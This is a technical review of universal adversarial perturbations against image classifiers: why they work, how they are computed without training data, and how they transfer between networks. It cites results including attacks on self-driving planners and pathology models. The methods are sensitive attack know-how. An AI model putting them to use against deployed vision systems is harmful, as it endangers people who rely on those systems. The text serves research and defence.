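A rough calculation shows why a small sample makes overfitting likely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, this norm is about √150,528, or 388, times that of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The smallest perturbation therefore has a norm of about 50.

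Suppose that the shortest pushes for different images had nothing in common. In so many dimensions they would be almost perpendicular, and the attacker could simply add them up. The sum of n perpendicular pushes of length 50 has a length of 50√n:

- For 500 images, the sum is about 1,100 long, well within the ℓ2 budget of 2,000. The attacker could fool the whole sample by memorising it, and v would affect a new image no more than random noise does.
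- For 10,000 images, the sum is 5,000 long. Even fooling 80% of them would take a length of about 4,500, so memorising is no longer possible within the budget.

With a large sample, the attacker can meet the budget only by using directions that work for many images, so the tiny gap at 10,000 images is evidence that such directions exist.

### Do decision boundaries share directions?

The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues divides explanations of UAPs into geometric and feature-based ones. The geometric explanation is that decision boundaries near different images face or bend in related ways.

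The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it meets it, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these directions for many images on the network CaffeNet and used them as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, so most of the perturbation directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

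If this sharing explains UAPs, even a random vector from the subspace should fool the network more often than ordinary noise does. The researchers drew one from the subspace spanned by the 100 most important directions, scaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and added it to images not used to find the subspace. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the full space and 85% for a UAP. The shared directions exist, but a random vector drawn from them fools the network less than half as often as a UAP does.

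Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, then worked out how much sharing is needed. Suppose that every image is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and that all the shortest pushes lie in a subspace of m dimensions. They proved that there is a v with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e × m) / δ

for which v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is the constant 2.718. The square root arises because a random vector of length L in m dimensions extends only about L/√m along any given direction. It has to be about √m long to cover a distance of 1.

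This theorem does not explain why UAPs for deep networks are so small. The researchers note that m is usually larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000, δ = 0.2 and a distance of 50 instead of 1, the bound is about 13,000, more than six times the budget that was enough in practice. The attacker also needs one fixed v and cannot choose between v and −v for each image. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, a v that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other further away, so it can fool only half of the images.

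Curvature helps with both problems. A person who stands one metre from a straight wall and walks parallel to it never reaches it. In a round room with a radius of 50 metres, the same walk ends at the wall after about ten metres, in either direction. Similarly, if the boundary bends around an image, a perturbation can cross it sideways. In a second theorem, the researchers assume a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends around most images along most directions, with a curvature of at least κ (one divided by the radius). Leaving out a factor that depends on δ, a UAP then exists with a norm of about

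1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

The proof also implies that most random vectors from this subspace are UAPs, so UAPs can be made by sampling from it. To test this, the researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the most curved directions of LeNet, a small early network. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled it on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest pushes, which ignores curvature, fooled the network less often.

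This is the best evidence for the geometric explanation, because nobody optimised these vectors to change labels. However, it comes from a small network and small images. The vectors were also a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images, compared with a tenth in the ImageNet experiments. For ImageNet, the 2017 paper shows cross-sections of decision boundaries instead of fooling ratios. CaffeNet's boundary bends strongly along a UAP and is almost flat along random directions, although the 2016 algorithm is not designed to find curvature. In most of the examples shown, VGG-16's boundary also bends along a direction computed from CaffeNet.

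A shared subspace would also explain why training on ten precomputed perturbations gave so little protection, because the subspace contains many other directions that still fool the model.

### Does the perturbation carry features of its own?

According to the feature explanation, a shared direction is a pattern that the network uses as evidence for some class, whatever else is in the image. The geometric results do not show what the direction represents.

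Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing a network's logits, the raw class scores it computes before converting them to probabilities. They recorded the logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together, then measured how strongly the combined logits correlated with each of the others. To check the method, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. The network gave the sum the label of one of the two images in 445 pairs, and in 96% of those, the label came from the image whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum.

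For a UAP that targeted the class "sea lion" on VGG-19, the logits of the perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the UAP alone and hardly at all with those of the original image. When moderate random noise replaced the UAP, the correlation with the original image's logits was 0.91. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that "images behave like noise" to it. If so, the UAP should work on unseen images because their content matters little. The attacker's choice of photographs for computing the UAP should also matter little, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results with photographs from other collections.

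By contrast, per-input perturbations on their own produced logits that correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image. The image's features remained stronger, even though the label changed. Such a perturbation works only together with its own image, which would explain why it is of little use on other images.

Part of this result follows from the attack's success. If v makes the model classify nearly every image as a "sea lion", the combined logits can't depend much on the image. The similar logits that v produces without any image are more informative, because the attacker never optimised v for that. The main analysis uses one photograph and one target class, and a supplement covers others. For an untargeted UAP, the perturbation still influenced the logits more than the image did, but by a smaller margin.

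The entropy measurements in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* fit this distinction, because only targeted UAPs clearly lowered a network's entropy. However, an attacker could keep the entropy near normal with almost no loss of targeted success. If the perturbation's features still dominate in that case, entropy does not capture their dominance.

### What a network can learn from perturbations alone

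If a UAP contains features of its target class, real members of the class might have those features too. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using targeted perturbations on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi. Their ℓ2 budget was 6 for images scaled from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 1,530 on a scale of 0 to 255.

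When magnified, many of the UAPs showed recognisable shapes, such as bird heads and car outlines. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each separately. The patches with the highest targeted success rates also looked most like the target class, though the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, by eye.

The UAPs also kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas per-input perturbations fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels. Adding a perturbation shifted to the right gives the same result as shifting the image to the left, adding the original perturbation, and then shifting the sum to the right. A UAP already works on shifted images, because they are as ordinary as the originals, and shifting the sum should have little effect on a network that recognises objects anywhere in the picture. However,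 in Xu and Singh's tests on a different network, a shift of at most two pixels removed almost half of an untargeted UAP's effect.

For the main experiment, Park and colleagues used a method that Ilyas and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for per-input perturbations. They gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class and relabelled the image to match. For example, a photograph of a dog might have a perturbation towards "bird" and the label "bird". The original content no longer predicts the label, so a new network trained on these images can learn to predict it only from the perturbations. They then tested that network on clean images with their true labels.

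| Images and budget | Trained on per-input perturbations | Trained on UAPs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, ℓ2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, ℓ∞ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

All three tasks have ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. A network therefore learns something about real images from UAPs, but much less than from per-input perturbations, even though people find UAPs easier to recognise. The accuracy is also low in absolute terms, since a network with random, untrained features reaches over 30% on the ImageNet groups if it learns from correctly labelled images.

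With a signal this weak, the accuracy might come from faint traces of the large, visible features that people use, rather than the small ones that only networks rely on. Park and colleagues tested this for the ℓ∞ perturbations by relabelling each image with the next class in a fixed cycle, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 26.5% to 19.1% but stayed above chance, so these traces explain only part of the accuracy.

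Repetition may also have caused the low accuracy. Many training images shared the same UAP, so the new network could have memorised a few patterns without learning anything general. Using more UAPs raised accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against this explanation, but UAPs for the same target looked much alike, so the extra ones may have added little variety.

Park and colleagues also computed perturbations for groups of K images, from one image (a per-input attack) up to 256:

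| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy dropped sharply between K = 8 and K = 32, but recognisable shapes appeared clearly only from about K = 64. Dividing the budget among more images does not fully explain the drop, since a per-input perturbation with half the budget gave 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for a full-budget perturbation shared by two images. Computing the perturbations from a single class of images barely helped, giving an accuracy of 23.9%.

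These results narrow the feature explanation. A per-input attacker can use whichever weak cues work on one image, and over many images these add up to a fairly good description of the target class. A universal attacker has to find a few patterns that outweigh almost any image. These patterns can dominate the network that the attacker computed them on while carrying little information about the class. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since a pattern that outweighs most images is also a direction that crosses most of their decision boundaries. However, the best evidence for the geometric explanation comes from untargeted UAPs, while the best evidence for the feature explanation comes from targeted ones.

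Park and colleagues also question how varied UAPs are. The 2016 paper treated five perturbations for GoogLeNet as diverse because they were nearly perpendicular. But two perturbations that show the same bird's head in different places can be nearly perpendicular too, since the inner product compares them pixel by pixel. When Park and colleagues added a penalty to make the perturbations differ inside the network, the same shapes appeared in new arrangements. If untargeted UAPs behave the same way, a defender who looks for recurring shapes may have fewer patterns to learn than one would expect from the inner products.

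## What can an attacker do without the victim's training data?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could compute their perturbations from the networks' training photographs because ImageNet is public. An attacker often can't do this, since a hospital doesn't publish the scans used to train its classifier, and companies that release a model's parameters often keep the training data private. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume access to the original training data.

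An attacker without the training data may still have something weaker. From most to least informative, the options are:

- **Data from the same distribution**, such as the attacker's own photographs of the streets where the victim's cars drive.
- **Unrelated public data**, such as pictures of rooms and landscapes for attacking a model that classifies objects.
- **Artificial images**, such as noise or geometric patterns that share some statistics with photographs.
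- **No images at all.**

New images from the same distribution should be almost as useful as the training images, because UAPs fool networks about as often on unseen images as on those used to compute them. Unrelated images work less well. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the 2016 algorithm on 10,000 pictures of places and tested the resulting perturbation on ImageNet classifiers. The fooling ratio on GoogLeNet was 28.2%, compared with 78.5% for a perturbation computed from ImageNet photographs. With Gaussian noise instead of pictures, the ratio was 10.6%, about the same as for a random perturbation. With no images, the algorithm didn't converge.

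### Maximising activations instead of errors

The 2016 algorithm needs images because it looks for changes in their labels. Fast Feature Fool, a 2017 method from the same group as Mopuri and colleagues, works without them. It looks for a perturbation v that produces the largest possible activations inside the network, on the assumption that these will drown out the activations from any image v is later added to.

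GD-UAP, the method in the 2018 paper, refines this idea. Let aᵢ(v) be the list of activations in convolutional layer i when the network receives v alone as its input. With K such layers, the attacker looks for the v that maximises

log( ‖a₁(v)‖₂ × ‖a₂(v)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(v)‖₂ ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Mopuri and colleagues found that using the product of the layers' activation norms gave stronger perturbations than using their sum. A likely reason is that a sum favours layers whose activations are already large. Raising one layer's norm from 1,000 to 1,010 adds as much to the sum as raising another's from 10 to 20, but the first change multiplies the product by only 1.01, while the second doubles it.

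The program starts from a random v and follows the gradient. Many values of v soon reach the limit of ±10, where further steps in the same direction have no effect. When that happens, the program halves v, which keeps the pattern and makes room for more changes.

The main weakness of this objective is that the network never sees v on its own during an attack. It sees v, with values between −10 and 10, on top of a picture with values between 0 and 255. Mopuri and colleagues therefore added two optional "priors", which replace aᵢ(v) with aᵢ(d + v) and average over many inputs d:

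- With the range prior, d is Gaussian noise with the same mean as the training data, spread so that 99.9% of its values fall between 0 and 255.
- With the data prior, d is a real training image. The objective stays the same and still ignores labels.

They measured the fooling ratios on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with full access to each network:

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
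|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without optimisation | 10.3% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 58.6% | 45.5% | 29.8% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 71.4% | 63.1% | 37.3% |
| GD-UAP, data prior | 83.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Fast Feature Fool had a fooling ratio of 47.1% on VGG-16, slightly higher than GD-UAP without a prior. GD-UAP's lead on that network therefore seems to come mostly from the noise. Its new objective did help when both methods had training images, raising the fooling ratio from 72.7% to 77.8%.

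The versions without training images still use some data. To decide when to stop, the program measures the fooling ratio on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, an unrelated public collection. Mopuri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has such photographs, and it probably is, but the range prior also requires the mean of the training data.

Results on VGG-16 suggest why large activations could lead to wrong labels. The relative change that v caused in the activations grew from layer to layer, and the perturbations that most changed the input to the final layer also had the highest fooling ratios. However, this comparison covers only a few perturbations of one network, and Khrulkov and Oseledets, who disturbed a single layer at a time, had found that a larger disturbance did not reliably change more labels.

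Because the objective doesn't use labels, it also works on models that don't predict them. Mopuri and colleagues attacked a network that estimates the distance to every point in a street photograph. Without an attack, 83% of its estimates were within a standard tolerance. Random noise made almost no difference, GD-UAP with no prior lowered the share to 69%, and the range prior lowered it to 46%. A perturbation made with real driving images left 71% within tolerance, but the errors it caused were larger.

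Perturbations made this way can also get past a defence trained on another kind. Akhtar and colleagues trained a rectifier on perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, and it reduced that algorithm's fooling ratio on GoogLeNet from 78.5% to 21.4%. It reduced the fooling ratio of GD-UAP with the range prior only from 71.4% to 46.6%.

### Unrelated photographs and artificial images

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned their idea that a UAP's own features outweigh those of the picture into an attack that uses proxy data, often called the dominant-feature method. The attacker picks a target class t and collects any convenient photographs. Let zᵢ(x) be the logit, or raw score, of class i. For each photograph x, the program minimises

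max( highest zᵢ(x + v) among i ≠ t, minus zₜ(x + v), −κ )

The loss falls as the target's logit rises, until that logit exceeds all others by κ. The program updates v only to raise the target's logit, not to lower the others, because lowering them would bring other classes into the optimisation.

Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for eight target classes from the ImageNet training set and from three proxy collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. The averages for VGG-16 were nearly identical:

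| Photographs used to compute v | Fooling ratio | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training data) | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| COCO | 92.2% | 75.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Places365 | 92.1% | 73.4% |

Of the five networks, VGG-19 lost the most targeted success, about seven points with Places365. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well than photographs, so the content of the proxy images matters somewhat.

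On GoogLeNet, switching from ImageNet to Places365 lowered the dominant-feature method's fooling ratio by 1.3 points, whereas a similar switch lowered the 2016 algorithm's by about 50. One possible reason is that the 2016 algorithm moves on as soon as an image's label changes. An object classifier may have low confidence in any label for a picture of a meadow, so a tiny perturbation may be enough to change the label. The dominant-feature method keeps working on the same picture until the target class wins by a margin, so v has to contain strong features of that class.

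The untargeted version of the 2020 method still needed the original training data, because its loss uses the correct label of each image, and a photograph of a meadow may have no correct label among the victim's classes. A later method removed this requirement with a loss based on cosine similarity. It minimises

z(x) · z(x + v) / ( ‖z(x)‖₂ ‖z(x + v)‖₂ )

where z(x) is the full list of logits. The value is 1 if v leaves the relative sizes of the logits unchanged, and falls as their pattern changes. Every input has logits, including inputs that show nothing at all, so the attacker can use jigsaw images, which are artificial patterns that imitate some of the statistics of photographs.

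An attacker with access to the network can also use it to generate images that stand in for the training data. A 2018 method starts from noise and changes it until the network classifies it with high confidence as, for example, a goldfish. It repeats this for other classes, then trains a second network to produce perturbations that fool the first one on these images, called "class impressions".

### How much does missing data cost?

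The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues puts these methods side by side. All figures are fooling ratios for an attacker with full access to the network:

| Method | Images used to compute v | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 47.1% | n/a |
| GD-UAP | Gaussian noise | 63.1% | 37.3% |
| Class impressions | Synthesised from the network | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| Cosine loss | Jigsaw images | 89.5% | 65.4% |
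| Dominant-feature | COCO photographs | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| 2016 algorithm | ImageNet training data | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Dominant-feature | ImageNet training data | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Cosine loss | ImageNet training data | 97.4% | 90.2% |

On VGG-16, the choice of method mattered more than access to the training data, since two methods that did not use the data beat the 2016 algorithm, which did. But the difference between 47.1% and 97.4% is a poor estimate of how much the data helps, because the two figures come from different methods. With the cosine loss, replacing training images with jigsaw images lowered the result by about 8 points on VGG-16 and 25 on ResNet-152. GD-UAP's results also fell more on ResNet-152 when it had to use noise. An estimate based on VGG-16 alone would therefore overstate how well an attacker can do without the data.

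The survey classes every method in the first five rows as "data-free", although COCO consists of real photographs. The COCO figures are averages over eight targeted perturbations, counting any label change as a success. The dominant-feature figures with training data come from an untargeted attack, which is easier. When both versions had a target, they differed by only 0.3 points on VGG-16.

### Noise from computer graphics

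All these methods need the network's gradients, but procedural noise doesn't. Film studios and game developers use it to generate textures such as smoke or marble from a short formula, and Co and colleagues noticed that UAPs look similar to these textures.

To make Perlin noise, a program lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a random direction. The value at a pixel is a smooth blend of contributions from the four surrounding grid points. The program adds finer copies of the pattern, called octaves, to get a total S for each pixel, and then computes

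sin(2π × k × S)

The sine turns gentle slopes into distinct bands, and a larger k makes the bands thinner. The attacker chooses only four numbers: the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid, the number of octaves, and k. Gabor noise, the other type that Co and colleagues tested, scatters many small striped blobs over the image and also has four parameters.

For comparison, they used random noise in which every value was either +16 or −16. This is the largest perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget of 16 allows, so the procedural patterns had no advantage in size. The table shows error rates for Inception v3, which got 22.3% of the unaltered photographs wrong:

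| Pattern | Median single pattern | Best single pattern | Best pattern for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 27.0% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 61.8% | 89.2% |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 73.2% | 93.6% |

Each column describes a different attacker. The median is a fair guide to what someone can achieve by generating one pattern without using the model or any data. Finding the best single pattern required testing all 1,000 candidates on 5,000 labelled photographs, a total of five million queries. The last column describes a per-input attack, not a universal one, and the paper's highest figure, 98.3% for VGG-19, comes from this kind of attack.

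Trying many patterns on each photograph raises the error rate even when the patterns are random noise. No single random pattern raised the rate from its original 22.3% to more than 27.9%, but choosing from 10,000 patterns for each photograph raised it to 46.8%. The per-photograph rate of 93.6% for Perlin noise should therefore be compared with 46.8%, not 27.9%.

An attacker who has a few photographs and can see the model's top label can find a good pattern with far fewer queries. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose which parameters to try next. With 50 photographs, it found a pattern within 100 evaluations, or 5,000 queries, and that pattern caused an error rate of 71.4% on 5,000 other photographs. Using 500 photographs raised the rate only to 72.9%. Having so few parameters limits both overfitting and improvement, and none of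 the tuned patterns beat the best of the 1,000 random ones.

Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise works because it combines the simple features that a network's early layers detect. The filters in those layers often look like the striped blobs of Gabor noise. If they are right, procedural noise excites the network's filters regardless of the picture, roughly as GD-UAP does, but its pattern is designed rather than optimised.

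### Data-free attacks since 2025

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) use the unfinished perturbation as a source of pictures. They noticed that a network gives different labels to different parts of a UAP. In one example, the network labelled the whole pattern "safe" but enlarged pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

Their method, PSP-UAP, repeats the following steps:

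1. Add the current v to random noise.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size.
3. Rotate or rescale each region, or shuffle its blocks.
4. Change v to increase the network's activations when v is added to these regions, giving more weight to regions where v has had little effect so far.

Lee and colleagues found that rotating, rescaling and shuffling plain noise weakened earlier data-free attacks, while applying the same changes to pieces of the perturbation strengthened them. This suggests that the pieces partly substitute for real images.

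At an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the average fooling ratio over five networks was 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier data-free method, from 2022. Most of the improvement was on ResNet-152, where the ratio rose from 73.2% to 85.7%. Older data-free methods still did better on AlexNet and GoogLeNet. SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that uses training images, averaged 95.9%, about 6 points above the 90.0% achieved without them. The gap ranged from 2 points on VGG-16 to 11 on GoogLeNet.

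These results aren't directly comparable with those in the survey's table. Lee and colleagues list GD-UAP at 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, while the survey lists it at 63.1% and 71.4%, probably because the trained networks or settings differed. PSP-UAP's 96.3% on VGG-16 is 33 points higher than the survey's figure for GD-UAP, but only about 6 points higher than the figure in the 2025 comparison.

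Lee and colleagues also used the ImageNet training set to choose the method's settings, such as the range of rotation angles. An attacker without that data would have to guess the settings or tune them on other data. This may weaken the attack only slightly, because its performance was stable over a wide range of settings.

Other recent attacks still use images but can work with a wider range of them. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents UTAP, which disrupts the internal features of models that analyse tissue samples. The paper concludes that a modest but diverse set of images is enough, and reports that random perturbations of the same size had little effect. LAMP (2026), a universal attack on models that process several images together with text, uses 17,000 samples from Mantis Instruct, a dataset for training such models. UnivIntruder (2025)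 also relies on public data. Public photographs cost an attacker almost nothing, so a method that needs no images is mainly useful against models whose inputs look unlike anything in public collections. However, most of the evidence for data-free attacks comes from classifiers of ordinary photographs.

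## When does a perturbation fool models it was not computed on?

An attacker with suitable images may still lack the victim model's parameters. The attacker then has to compute v on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the victim. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how often this succeeds. They computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and tested it on all six. The table shows the fooling ratios:

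| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
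| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

Random noise of this size changes only about 10% of labels, so even the lowest fooling ratio, 39.2%, shows some transfer. An attacker who used GoogLeNet instead of VGG-16 as the surrogate would have been almost a third less successful on other networks. The perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the lowest fooling ratios on their own networks and the highest on the others, so success on the surrogate did not predict success on other networks.

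Transfer was strongest between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of one design with 16 and 19 layers, and each one's perturbation fooled the other on just over 73% of images. CaffeNet and VGG-F, both small eight-layer networks, had similar rates, with 74.0% in one direction and 71.8% in the other. Outside these two pairs, no transfer rate exceeded 64.0%. The rate could also depend heavily on direction. VGG-19's perturbation fooled VGG-F on 64.0% of images, while VGG-F's fooled VGG-19 on 42.1%.

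A perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than half of the images. They conclude that such a perturbation is likely to fool an unknown network. But all six networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same collection of photographs, so this comparison only tests transfer between architectures. A network trained on other data for another task could be much harder to fool.

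### The best surrogate can change

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, ran the 2016 algorithm again on four of these networks and on AlexNet, which closely resembles CaffeNet. They used the same budget and the same number of images, but some of the results were very different:

| Surrogate and victim | Fooling ratio, 2016 | Fooling ratio, 2025 |
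|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 31.3% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | 58.0% | 30.5% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-16 | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| GoogLeNet to VGG-16 | 39.2% | 49.8% |
| GoogLeNet to itself | 78.9% | 55.0% |

In the 2025 run, GoogLeNet was as good a surrogate as the VGG networks. Its perturbation had a mean fooling ratio of 42.0% on the other four networks, compared with 41.2% for VGG-16's and 41.4% for VGG-19's. The architectures had not changed, so the difference from the earlier results is probably due to differences between the trained copies of each network or between the two implementations of the algorithm. The evidence that VGG-19 is an especially good surrogate therefore comes from one set of trained networks. The finding that perturbations transfer better between similar networks is better supported, because the two VGG networks again had the highest transfer of any pair.

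### Making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how using several surrogates can help an attacker. Suppose that each model's most effective direction for v has length 1 and combines a part of length 0.6 shared by all models with a part of length 0.8 specific to that model, all at right angles to one another. A perturbation along one model's direction then has an alignment (the cosine of the angle) of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with an unseen model's direction. If the attacker adds the directions of two surrogates, the alignment rises to 0.44, because the shared parts point the same way and so make up more of the sum. Four surrogates give 0.50, and no number of surrogates gives more than 0.60. However, alignment with each surrogate's own direction falls from 1 with one surrogate to 0.82 with two.

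In practice, the attacker with m surrogates f₁ to fₘ maximises the average of their losses:

(1/m) × Σⱼ loss(fⱼ(x + v), y), averaged over the images x, subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried this with AlexNet and VGG-16. The results below are for SGA, the 2023 attack that combines gradients from many small batches, with 10,000 images:

| Victim | AlexNet alone | VGG-16 alone | Both |
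|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 46.6% | 52.5% | 60.5% |
| VGG-19 | 59.8% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.3% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

Adding AlexNet to VGG-16 as a surrogate raised the fooling ratio by eight points on GoogLeNet and three on ResNet-152, but slightly lowered it on VGG-19, which VGG-16 already resembles. A better single surrogate could beat the pair, as GoogLeNet did on ResNet-152 with a fooling ratio of 55.0%. An attacker who can guess the victim's architecture may therefore gain more from using a similar surrogate than from adding another, although results from one pair are weak evidence about larger groups.

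Input transformations add variety without requiring other networks. At each step, the attacker applies a random change T to the perturbed image, such as resizing or padding it, and computes the gradient through f(T(x + v)). A surrogate with T in front of it is in effect a slightly different model, so averaging over many changes imitates an ensemble. It also keeps v from depending on exact pixel positions, which change if the victim resizes its input. Xu and Singh average over distortions in much the same way, but their aim is for v to survive changes made before the image reaches a known model, rather than to fool an unknown one.

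A third approach, used by Khrulkov and Oseledets, disturbs the features in a hidden layer instead of maximising the loss on the final label. This should transfer better because the early layers of different image networks are more alike than their last layers, which are tied to one model's classes. However, disturbing the features doesn't always change the output.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) compared the strength of two attacks on four planners, which are models that choose a self-driving car's path from camera images. A per-input attack on the image features lowered the driving score by 19% to 23% on three planners and had no effect on the fourth. An attack aimed at the chosen path lowered it by 40% to 80%. Both attacks had full access to the planners, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weaker feature attack would have transferred better to other models.

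### Varying the model's parameters

Zhang, Xu and colleagues look for variety within a single surrogate. Earlier universal attacks keep the surrogate's parameters θ fixed while computing v. The perturbation can then overfit to those parameter values, much as it can overfit to a small sample of images, and may not fool a network with different parameters.

Their method, DM-UAP, alters both the parameters and the images while it computes v. In the notation used so far, with f_θ for the model with parameters θ, the attacker maximises

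(1/n) × Σᵢ loss(f_θᵢ\*(xᵢ\* + v), yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the surrogate's label for the clean image xᵢ. For each image, the altered parameters θᵢ\* and altered image xᵢ\* are the pair that minimises

loss(f_θ′(x′), yᵢ), subject to ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂ ≤ r

The inner problem makes the original label as secure as possible, and v must still change it. A perturbation that works only on images near a decision boundary, or only with the exact original parameters, therefore no longer does well. With ρ = 0, only the images change, as in the earlier method AT-UAP (2022). With r = 0 as well, the objective is the ordinary average loss.

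Solving the inner problem separately for each image would require thousands of copies of the model, so DM-UAP uses one altered model per batch:

1. Reset the model to its original parameters and take a batch of images.
2. Adjust the parameters in small steps that lower the loss on the unaltered images.
3. Adjust the images to lower the loss further on the altered model.
4. Change v to raise the loss on the altered images and model, and clip v to the budget.

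The limits ρ and r start small and grow with each pass through the data, so that v faces easy cases first.

The altered models stay very close to the original. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, and the main experiments set ρ to 1, which changes each parameter by less than 0.0001 if the change is spread evenly. The images can change much more. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the limit of r = 32 allows a root-mean-square change of about 21 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, twice the budget for v. The altered images don't have to look natural, because the attacker uses them only to compute v.

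### How much DM-UAP improves transfer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed perturbations on each of five networks and tested them on all five. Their published averages include the network that v was computed on. The averages below leave it out, so each covers 20 combinations of surrogate and victim:

| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 39.8% | 19.8% |
| Average loss, fixed model and images | 56.1% | 32.2% |
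| AT-UAP (alters images) | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| SGA (combines gradients from small batches) | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| DM-UAP (alters parameters and images) | 64.3% | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that DM-UAP beat the best earlier method, SGA, by an average of 12.108 percentage points (written as "%"). That figure is for 500 images and includes success on the surrogates themselves. On other networks, the gain was 11.5 points with 500 images and 3.1 points with 10,000. More than 40% of the published gain came from one surrogate, ResNet-152, which SGA had trouble fooling even directly with only 500 images. DM-UAP's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer images. With 500, it transferred almost as well as SGA did with 10,000.

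The comparison with AT-UAP comes closest to isolating the effect of altering the parameters, since both methods alter the images. DM-UAP was ahead by 6.6 points with 10,000 images and 10.7 with 500. But DM-UAP also introduced the growing limits and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, so altering the parameters may not account for the whole difference.

The ablations, which switch off or rearrange parts of the method, support the design but provide less evidence about transfer. Altering both parameters and images worked better than altering either alone, and growing limits worked better than constant ones. Adjusting the parameters first and the images second beat leaving both unchanged on all five networks. The reverse order was sometimes worse than no adjustment, and alternating between the two was always worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had expected this, because a model fitted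 to altered images can drift away from real ones. They compared the orders by white-box success on the surrogate, so the results don't show how well DM-UAP transfers with each order.

Even when the parameters were altered, adding a second surrogate did not consistently raise the fooling ratio. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate and 10,000 images, DM-UAP had a mean fooling ratio of 67.1% on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Adding AlexNet as a second surrogate raised the mean to 69.7%. With 500 images, adding AlexNet lowered the mean from 60.9% to 60.5%.

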